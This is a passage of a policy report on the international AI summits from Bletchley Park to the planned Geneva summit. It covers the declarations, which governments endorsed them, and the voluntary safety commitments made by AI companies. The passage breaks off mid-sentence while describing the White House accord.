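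The government had itself treated China as a threat. As Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out, it had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network and had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge in its latest foreign policy review. Two weeks before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. China had accepted the invitation by then, but Chatham House thought it might withdraw at the last minute.

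*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a paper from the British research group GovAI, warned that China's presence might also cause practical problems by making other guests less enthusiastic, increasing disagreement and discouraging people from discussing sensitive subjects. GovAI suggested that smaller side meetings could partly solve these problems, and the organisers arranged one.

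### Two days at Bletchley Park

China took a full part in the first day. Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology, shared the stage at the opening with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. According to Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Wu defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel, an analyst at a Washington think tank, thought the remark about rights referred to the chip restrictions.

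The guests then divided into roundtables. The programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists four on risks: misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society. Guests at four more discussed what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

On the second day Britain held two meetings at the same time. Sunak chaired one for leaders of "like-minded" countries and the heads of AI companies, without China. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired the other for ministers from all 28 countries, which Wu attended. But Wu did not appear in the official photograph, and Britain would not discuss who had attended, so a journalist asked Sunak why China had been missing from the final day. The Chinese science ministry confirmed only afterwards that Wu had been there, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders'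 AI Meeting*. Britain had planned this split, but its silence made it look like a snub.

At Sunak's meeting, ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after their release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives the details, including a plan for governments to share results with other countries where a model will be used. Reuters reported that China did not agree to the testing proposal and would not say why.

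Clifford gave MPs a different account, saying Britain had decided early on not to discuss testing with China because the tests would be intrusive and required countries that already cooperated on security. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it. That was a good reason for each group of companies to deal with its own governments, but risks could still spread between the two markets because anyone can download an openly released model, whichever country it comes from. Wu had defended open release the day before.

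### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

Britain published the declaration on the first day of talks, in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), so officials must have settled the wording before the guests arrived. Clifford described contact with the White House as weekly at first and daily by the end. Settling the text in advance guaranteed the host a result, but it also meant that nothing the guests said at the roundtables could change it.

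In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the governments agreed that the most capable models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI making disinformation worse. They did not mention extinction, although Sunak had quoted the scientists' statement on it a week earlier. Their definition of frontier AI refers to "today's most advanced models", so it never goes out of date, but it gives regulators no fixed threshold to apply.

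States set themselves two tasks:

- **Evidence.** They would identify the risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them.
- **Policy.** Each country would develop its own policies according to the risks, including ways to test models, and would accept that other countries' approaches may differ.

They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. The text includes "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. One of these uses weakens the central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI.

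The governments asked less of companies. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including by testing them. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities, but did not say how open to be or by when.

The declaration places no limit on what companies may build. It contains no licences, deadlines or penalties, and no duty to warn other countries about an accident. Bias, privacy and fairness appear in an early paragraph, but the list of tasks is about frontier AI. The text does not mention military uses or open release. Clifford told MPs that open release had been one of the most difficult subjects, along with how broadly to define safety and what to do about the many countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it.

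The chair's summary shows that participants also discussed bolder ideas during the two days: turning voluntary promises into law, presuming certain models dangerous until proven safe, and testing models during training. They agreed to return to these ideas at later summits.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the three African guests. New Zealand, which was on the guest list, joined almost a year later, in October 2024. Like other declarations, this one created no formal obligations, as Clifford confirmed to MPs.

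Clifford also admitted that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They also got the United States and China to accept the same description of the danger, and governments to agree on an expert report, some testing and two more summits. A declaration covering every effect of AI might have attracted as many endorsements, but it would have been harder to turn into a short list of tasks with someone responsible for each.

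### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea held the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024) reports that the leaders met by video on the first day. They endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), whose title shows a broader agenda than Bletchley's. In an annex, they backed cooperation between AI safety institutes. Companies also made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit.

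The ten countries that endorsed the Seoul Declaration, along with the EU, were the same ones that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park. All ten countries are rich. They nevertheless affirmed the need to "actively include" a wide range of voices, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The next day, ministers from a larger group endorsed a separate text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They promised to work together on thresholds for severe risks. A threshold is the point at which a model's risks would be unacceptable unless its developer added safeguards, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the example of a model that helps someone build biological or chemical weapons. Ministers also had in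 mind models that evade human oversight, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

This went further than the Bletchley Declaration, because a threshold would give testers something to check a model against, which the "potential" for catastrophe does not. But the ministers set no thresholds in Seoul and promised only to develop proposals over the following months, despite a Computer Weekly headline that they would "set red lines".

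Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement. Mexico and New Zealand had not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed it but did not endorse this statement. Ireland's absence matters little because the EU took part. China sent a representative to the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, MLex reported. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, names 20 governments, and China was the only one that did not endorse the statement. Its reasons are unclear, but Chinese officials may have seen little benefit in the text because the ministers agreed to cooperate on guidelines for testing, and Britain had kept China out of the talks on testing at Bletchley Park.

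| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsed |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries, the EU and 9 companies | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not endorse |

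Sunak's decision to invite China therefore won Chinese support for a general text, but not for the more specific one that followed. Drexel had warned in November 2023 against reading much into Bletchley, since the United States was waging something close to economic war on China over AI. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Henshall that rivals can still cooperate where their interests overlap, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The outcome at Seoul fits Drexel's view better. But the invitation may have had a slower effect inside China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a group of Chinese experts with international connections set up a counterpart to the Western safety institutes after Bletchley, which could take part in talks on frontier risks.

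### Missing guests and present harms

The technology writer Stephanie Hare complained before the summit that civil society was "noticeably absent". Writing in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views from the British defence institute RUSI, she listed trade unions and groups concerned with human rights, children and the environment as missing. The final guest list included several organisations that study present harms, among them the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. But much of her complaint was justified, because the list had no trade union, children's charity or environmental group.

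Other critics, including experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, thought the government was paying too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harm AI was already causing.

Clifford and Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technology, answered both complaints before MPs. Mian thought reporters had greatly exaggerated the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Clifford rejected the label "long-term" for frontier risks because the next generation of models was due within a year. One of the roundtables had dealt with bias and other social harms, and Britain's new AI Safety Institute had shown guests there that a model gave less ambitious career advice when given clues that the user was working class. The organisers had also held events with the Royal Society,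 the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK to hear from people who would not be at Bletchley Park.

They also answered that existing efforts, at home and abroad, already dealt with present harms. The MPs doubted that British efforts were adequate. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that Britain's scheme for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use was voluntary and had produced only six reports in more than a year. Meanwhile, the new American safety institute was going to give regulators technical guidance on problems such as discrimination. Mian accepted that the disclosure scheme needed more work, but thought British regulators already had the necessary powers.

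This answer was even less use to developing countries. Most of them did not belong to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe or the G7, the four bodies Britain had pointed to for work on other harms, and most were not at Bletchley Park. Those that attended endorsed the declaration, but participants warned that poorer countries would feel the effects of AI without having the technology to build their own. China called for more representation for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. Britain and its partners, including Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, announced £80 million for responsible AI projects in Africa. That money could help people there use AI, but it gave African governments no say over how companies develop it.

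Britain could probably have invited more campaigners and trade unionists to the roundtables without delaying the declaration, which was ready before those discussions began. Inviting more governments would have been harder, because each would have wanted changes to the text before endorsing it. Widening the agenda would have reopened the argument over what counts as safety, which was already one of the hardest parts of the talks.

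Britain had no power to keep later summits narrow. Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host AI safety summits, but that each host would set the agenda. The next summit, in Seoul, left "safety" out of its name and had innovation and inclusivity on its agenda.

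## Holding a summit on a broad agenda: Paris, New Delhi and the plans for Geneva

The hosts of the next two summits wanted to discuss far more than frontier AI. The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 covered jobs, culture, energy and public services, and the New Delhi summit a year later focused on economic and social development. Many more governments endorsed the resulting texts than at Bletchley Park or Seoul, but the texts contain much less about the most capable models.

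### Why France chose "action"

France called its event the AI Action Summit. Unlike "safety", the word "action" suggested useful projects rather than another discussion of danger. France also had an AI industry to promote, including the model developer Mistral. Around the time of the summit, France presented a plan for €109 billion of investment in AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

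A host was free to set a broad agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin School policy memo published a few weeks before the Paris meeting, observed that the main focus of each summit had largely followed the host's national priorities. The memo accepted that a summit only about safety could look too negative. But it warned that general subjects such as misinformation would bring in a much larger group of companies and could entangle the series in older disputes, like the one over regulating social media.

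The organisers divided the work into five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The working group on governance included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. Its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months to find points of consensus and to map the subjects that need governing, from technical standards to ethics guidelines. Outsiders therefore had far more time to influence the preparations than the guests at Bletchley Park, where the declaration had been written before they arrived.

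Safety was one part of one theme, and some participants thought it got less attention than that. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says that the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, and that delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. It also says there was little discussion of the harm AI was already doing. If so, the broader agenda did not bring the attention to present harms that some critics of Bletchley Park had wanted.

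### What governments agreed in Paris

Governments and international organisations announced several new bodies:

- **A platform and incubator for public interest AI**, to support shared data, open models, audits and training. Its nine founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.
- **An observatory on energy, AI and data centres** at the International Energy Agency. The agency's head promised to open it on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.
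- **A coalition for environmentally sustainable AI**, which France founded with two UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union and the environment programme UNEP.
- **A network of observatories** to study how AI affects jobs.

The governments' joint text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Officials had again settled it in advance. EU member states voted in writing and had unanimously approved endorsing it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025).

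In the Paris summit statement, governments set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without a few companies dominating the market, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and better coordination between international bodies (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They favoured "open AI models", a subject the Bletchley Declaration had left out because it was so contentious. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue.

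Safety takes up one short paragraph. Governments commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm or thresholds for severe risks, although ministers had promised in Seoul to develop proposals for such thresholds.

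News reports give different numbers of signatories. The French presidency's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, and the Canadian list matches it. Another version of the release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), counts Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face. Climate Action counted 61 countries. Every version of the list includes China and India but not the United States or Britain.

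### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit on its second day that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" (quoted in The Brussels Times) could kill a young industry, and he criticised the EU's rules for technology companies. He also wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and to be free of ideological bias.

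The speech made the American attitude clear but does not fully explain the refusal to sign, because the statement regulates nothing. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason. According to RUSI, The Times of London reported during the summit that American officials had set three conditions for the text: it was not to mention existential risk, AI's effects on the environment or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it makes sustainability a priority and refers repeatedly to UN initiatives. If the Times report was accurate, France met one of the three conditions.

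The British prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest" and was joining other initiatives at the summit. Britain's more specific complaints, about global governance and national security, had some basis, since the Paris statement does not settle which international body should do what, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which deals with neither subject. These complaints therefore probably don't fully explain why Britain refused to sign in Paris, though this doesn't prove that it was following the United States.

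Paris also showed that a host can lose some signatures by setting a broad agenda, because a government that cares about only one subject has more paragraphs to object to. The United States might have objected less to a statement about testing frontier models than to one about the environment and the UN, although Vance's speech suggests it would not have welcomed either.

### New Delhi, February 2026

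India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, opened its own, the AI Impact Summit, on 16 February 2026. It organised the programme around three "sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or themes, each with a working group. The themes were skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

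About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. The event included a trade fair and a public festival. India set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026). The same article reports more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for "deep tech" (companies that build on scientific research). The headline of Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the boost to India at $200 billion. These are sums investors said they would spend, and some of the projects may never happen. AI companies also made new voluntary promises about their models.

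The New Delhi Declaration has a section for each theme, and most sections point to a document or platform that India had prepared with its partners. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the full text. The main items are:

- a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, to widen access to the basic resources for building and using it;
- a Global AI Impact Commons, through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere;
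- a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices;
- an international network of institutions that use AI in science;
- principles and handbooks on retraining workers and on building energy-efficient AI.

Governments mostly "take note" of these items, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that a document exists without approving its contents. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of about two pages, and governments promise to respect national sovereignty. The section on trust deals with the security of AI systems and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "human rights".

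India circulated drafts before the summit, as Britain and France had done. EU governments received a revised draft on 10 February, with a blank space for the number of countries (Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). Fortune reported that participants expected the final declaration on Friday 20 February, but it appeared late on Saturday. By then 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

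The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Governments in open conflict with each other could accept the same text because it committed them to almost nothing. It also came much closer than the Paris statement to the conditions the United States had reportedly set a year earlier. It mentions neither existential risk nor the United Nations, and it treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency.

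### What a broad agenda gains and loses

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Risks of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, work, culture, trust, governance | Development and access, in seven themes |
| **Participants** | 28 governments; about 150 people | 20 governments on the official list | People from over 100 countries | About 118 countries |
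| **Text** | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration; Ministerial Statement | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | New Delhi Declaration |
| **Endorsers** | 28 states and the EU | 10 states and the EU; 27 states and the EU | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency |
| **United States** | Yes | Yes, both | No | Yes |
| **Britain** | Yes | Yes, both | No | Yes |
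| **China** | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| **Follow-up body** | Expert panel for the International AI Safety Report | Network of AI safety institutes | Public interest AI platform; energy observatory; sustainable AI coalition | Trusted AI Commons and other voluntary platforms |

The number of states endorsing a summit text more than tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, partly because more governments were invited. Britain invited 27 other governments and all of them endorsed its declaration, while many of the countries represented in Paris and New Delhi are not listed as endorsers. Still, the later summits reached states that the earlier ones had not. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text, although Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris, were not among the twelve.

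A broad agenda attracts these governments because it addresses their interests. A country with no frontier AI company has little to contribute to a discussion about testing frontier models, but it may badly want computing power, trained staff and a say in how the technology spreads. Poorer countries had complained about this mismatch at Bletchley Park, and France and India responded. Four of the nine founders of the public interest platform are in Africa or Asia.

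As the agenda broadened, governments paid less attention to frontier risk. At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, they had set themselves tasks for dealing with severe risks. In Paris they only thanked the earlier hosts for their work on safety, and in New Delhi they did not use the word "safety". Models became much more capable over the same period, so this was a serious loss for anyone who saw the summits mainly as a way to manage the models' dangers.

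The broader agenda was only one cause. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration would probably have resisted strong language on safety at a summit with a narrow agenda too. The Seoul summit had also added innovation and inclusivity to its programme while still addressing severe risks. But only 27 countries, not including China, backed the Seoul ministers' statement on those risks. A host that wants 90 governments to endorse a statement needs wording they can all accept, and strong language about a few American and Chinese companies is likely to be among the first things cut.

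Extra endorsements also do little by themselves to reduce the risks from the most capable AI models, because few governments have jurisdiction over the companies that train them. The two most important of those governments, the United States and China, again endorsed the same text at New Delhi, but it contained no promises about these models.

### The plans for Geneva

Switzerland's motto for the next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, the official page of the Swiss communications office (BAKOM), lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress for all, and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The official description again includes the word "safe", but neither priority refers specifically to frontier AI.

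The Swiss Federal Council announced the motto on 12 August 2026, when it appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate for the summit. Running a laboratory that many governments fund together is useful experience for a job that requires cooperation between scientists and rival states. Another official involved, Thomas Schneider of the communications office, formerly chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI (biographical note to Schneider, 2026, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

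The Swiss government wants companies to pay part of the summit's budget of about 6 million Swiss francs, according to the newspaper Blick. Blick also repeats reports in other Swiss media that the government has decided against a meeting of heads of state and government to save money. Switzerland would then lose the influence that leaders have over chief executives. But the Seoul summit's most specific text on frontier risk came from ministers, so a meeting of ministers could still produce something useful. The company funding is more awkward, because the summit is partly about whether the public can trust those companies.

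An internal paper by the Swiss department responsible for communications, published as UVEK (2026), shows that Switzerland became the host through informal contacts. Officials were already in touch with the Indian organisers, and the department advised the cabinet that it was time to tell India clearly whether Switzerland was willing to hold the next summit. The cabinet expressed its intention to host in June 2025 and confirmed it in January 2026, but left the final decision to India. No group of countries voted on the choice, and there were no published rules on who could apply.

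The United Arab Emirates is the planned host for 2028. Its state news agency announced this during the New Delhi summit and said the country would also co-chair the Geneva summit (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026). President Parmelin of Switzerland also named it as the 2028 host (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). But at a later online meeting, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits (Global Network Initiative, *Collective Stewardship*). The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, treated the Emirates' role as unconfirmed (*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*). It attributes this kind of uncertainty to the lack of a secretariat and of an open process for choosing hosts.

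### Proposals for continuity

The Oxford Martin memo of January 2025 sets out a detailed plan to fix these problems. Its 30 authors include researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing and from Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits contributed at a workshop. Not every author agrees with every recommendation. Velasco and colleagues propose splitting each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of countries would negotiate on the most capable AI, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. In the second, a much larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public, on an agenda chosen by the host. They recommend that governments seeking a political declaration concentrate their efforts on the first track.

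The other proposals are meant to keep work going from one summit to the next:

- **Hosts.** The summit would rotate between regions, and core countries in each region would bid for it. The group would choose the host two years ahead.
- **Staff.** A small team would stay on from summit to summit and work alongside the host's own officials.
- **Agenda.** The past, present and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika", as they do in the G20. A committee of the core group would keep a plan covering several years, but each host would have the final say over what its summit produces.
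- **Meetings.** Officials and technical experts would meet between the yearly summits to check progress on earlier promises.

The choice of core countries is the most contentious part. The suggested list has 15 countries and the EU. It includes the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not Switzerland or any country in Africa or Latin America. Only core members could host under this plan, so Geneva would not have qualified, even though Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues that all the major AI powers will attend. They acknowledge that a selective group may look elitist and suggest reviewing the criteria periodically.

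A secretariat raises a similar problem, because governments have to agree on where to put it. The OECD has the staff and already supports the Global Partnership on AI, but China is not a member and might not trust it. Hosts may also lose interest if they can't shape the event. Presidents and prime ministers have put effort into these summits partly because they could promote their own ideas and industries there. Velasco and colleagues worry that rigid rules would weaken the political support the summits depend on.

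A troika would be the easiest part to adopt, since it needs no new institution and successive hosts already work together. Britain helped South Korea organise the Seoul summit, India co-chaired the Paris summit, and Switzerland prepared with India's help. But this cooperation did not keep the summits on the same subject, as India helped plan the Paris summit and then chose seven themes of its own. A troika would do more to keep frontier risk on the agenda if its members also agreed on a few items that every host must take up, such as the unfinished thresholds from Seoul.

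*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), written by a partly different group of authors, found that the series had grown in size and participation but still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and improvised staffing. It repeated earlier calls for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings, so that wider participation would not take away from work on frontier AI. The UN's Global Dialogue strengthens this case because it gives every member state another place to discuss AI, so a summit with a smaller core group would exclude fewer countries from the debate than it would have in 2023.

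## Getting promises from AI companies and checking them

Governments have asked AI companies for promises at several of the AI summits because the companies have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Even if a minister says that a country's developers will test for dangerous abilities, the developers have to run the tests. A company's promise can also take effect as soon as the chief executive agrees, while the Council of Europe's AI convention is still waiting for ratifications.

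Companies sometimes sign AI agreements when their governments won't. China endorsed neither of the governments' texts from the Seoul summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed the companies' commitments there. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a French-led declaration that the United States did not sign.

These promises are weak because a company can drop them as easily as it made them. At Bletchley Park, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

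### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included OpenAI, xAI, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. An update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.ai, also from China, bringing the total to 20.

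There are eight commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, groups under three outcomes. The main one is that each company will publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will measure and control the risks of its frontier models. Companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to do this. According to the UK government's announcement and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a company that keeps the commitments does the following:

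1. It assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It takes advice on these from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one.
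4. If it can't keep the risks below the thresholds, it agrees "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that a model must not give someone without scientific training enough help to make a dangerous virus. Before release, the company compares how well untrained volunteers can plan the work with and without the model. If the model makes a large difference, the company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests again. If testers can still get the help they want, the company has to withhold the model.

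In this example the company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company under commercial pressure could technically keep its promise by setting a higher threshold. Shared thresholds would prevent that, but the ministers in Seoul promised only to work on developing them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the promise not to develop or deploy as a strong one because it puts preventing an emergency ahead of the commercial pressure to release. This promise is also the hardest to check, since outsiders rarely hear about models that companies decide not to release. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That shows a leading company will sometimes hold a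 model back, but not that its promise in Seoul was the reason.

### How many companies delivered

Checking whether a company has published a framework is much easier. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four in September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so those two did not result from the summit.

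In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025) examined nine policies that had appeared since its previous analysis. It checked whether they contained the same components as the earlier ones, including:

- capability thresholds;
- security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- safeguards against misuse of a deployed model;
- conditions under which the company would stop a deployment.

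By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, from the same month, reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies.

That figure depends on what counts as a framework. METR listed documents from IBM and Samsung separately as "similar" publications in response to the Seoul commitments. Including them would probably raise the total to 14.

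The deadline seems to have helped. More than half of the 12 frameworks date from 2025, with publication clustered around the Paris summit. Some of those companies might have published anyway, but it is unlikely that so many chose the same few months by coincidence.

The quality of the frameworks is less encouraging. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores were low. The researchers, from the research group SaferAI, accept that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. But they also found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would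 do, judge whether its planned response was adequate or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

This matters more now that lawmakers have begun to write the frameworks into reporting requirements, as Stelling and colleagues note. If a law obliges a company to follow its own framework, a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one that made precise promises. Lawmakers could avoid rewarding vagueness by also setting minimum requirements for what a framework must contain.

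The frameworks also have gaps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update, they deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and models that act autonomously, and many do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to the harm it could do. The update also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This may be partly because outsiders can often see whether a company marks its images but can't easily see how well it guards its servers.

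Frameworks also don't always prevent accidents. OpenAI published its first framework two and a half years before the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in began in an internal test, whereas the frameworks focus on what a company does before it deploys a model to customers.

### The G7's code and questionnaire

The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process lists 11 actions for AI developers. These include testing models throughout their development, publicly reporting their capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, investing in security and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary, and at first companies had no standard way to show that they were following it.

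In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to fill this gap. A company answers a long questionnaire about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers online. By September 2025, when the OECD analysed the first reports, 20 organisations had taken part, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Not all of the 20 train frontier models.

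Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare the answers more easily than they can compare the Seoul frameworks. But the companies are reporting on themselves, and the OECD doesn't send anyone to check. A company can describe its testing in a few general sentences and still count as having reported.

### New Delhi: usage data and languages

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two promises that suited the host's agenda. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam, Gnani, BharatGen and Soket AI, according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026).

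Before the next summit, the companies will use anonymised data from their own products to publish statistics on how people around the world use AI at work. Labour ministries need to know which tasks people give to AI models so that they can plan training or judge which jobs are at risk, and only the companies have that information. According to Mint's *AI Summit* (2026), the figures are also meant to provide a baseline, so that later summits can track how adoption changes from region to region.

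The companies will also test how well their models work in a selection of languages and cultural settings, because most existing tests favour English. But each company can choose its own tools, benchmarks and models. A company that already works on Hindi and Spanish could probably comply without doing anything new.

Neither commitment deals with severe risks. The promise on data does have a deadline, the Geneva summit in June 2027, and anyone will be able to see whether a company has published something. But there is no minimum, so a single chart might be enough.

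### The White House accord

The United States has preferred to get promises from companies at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The text is a single page plus signatures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

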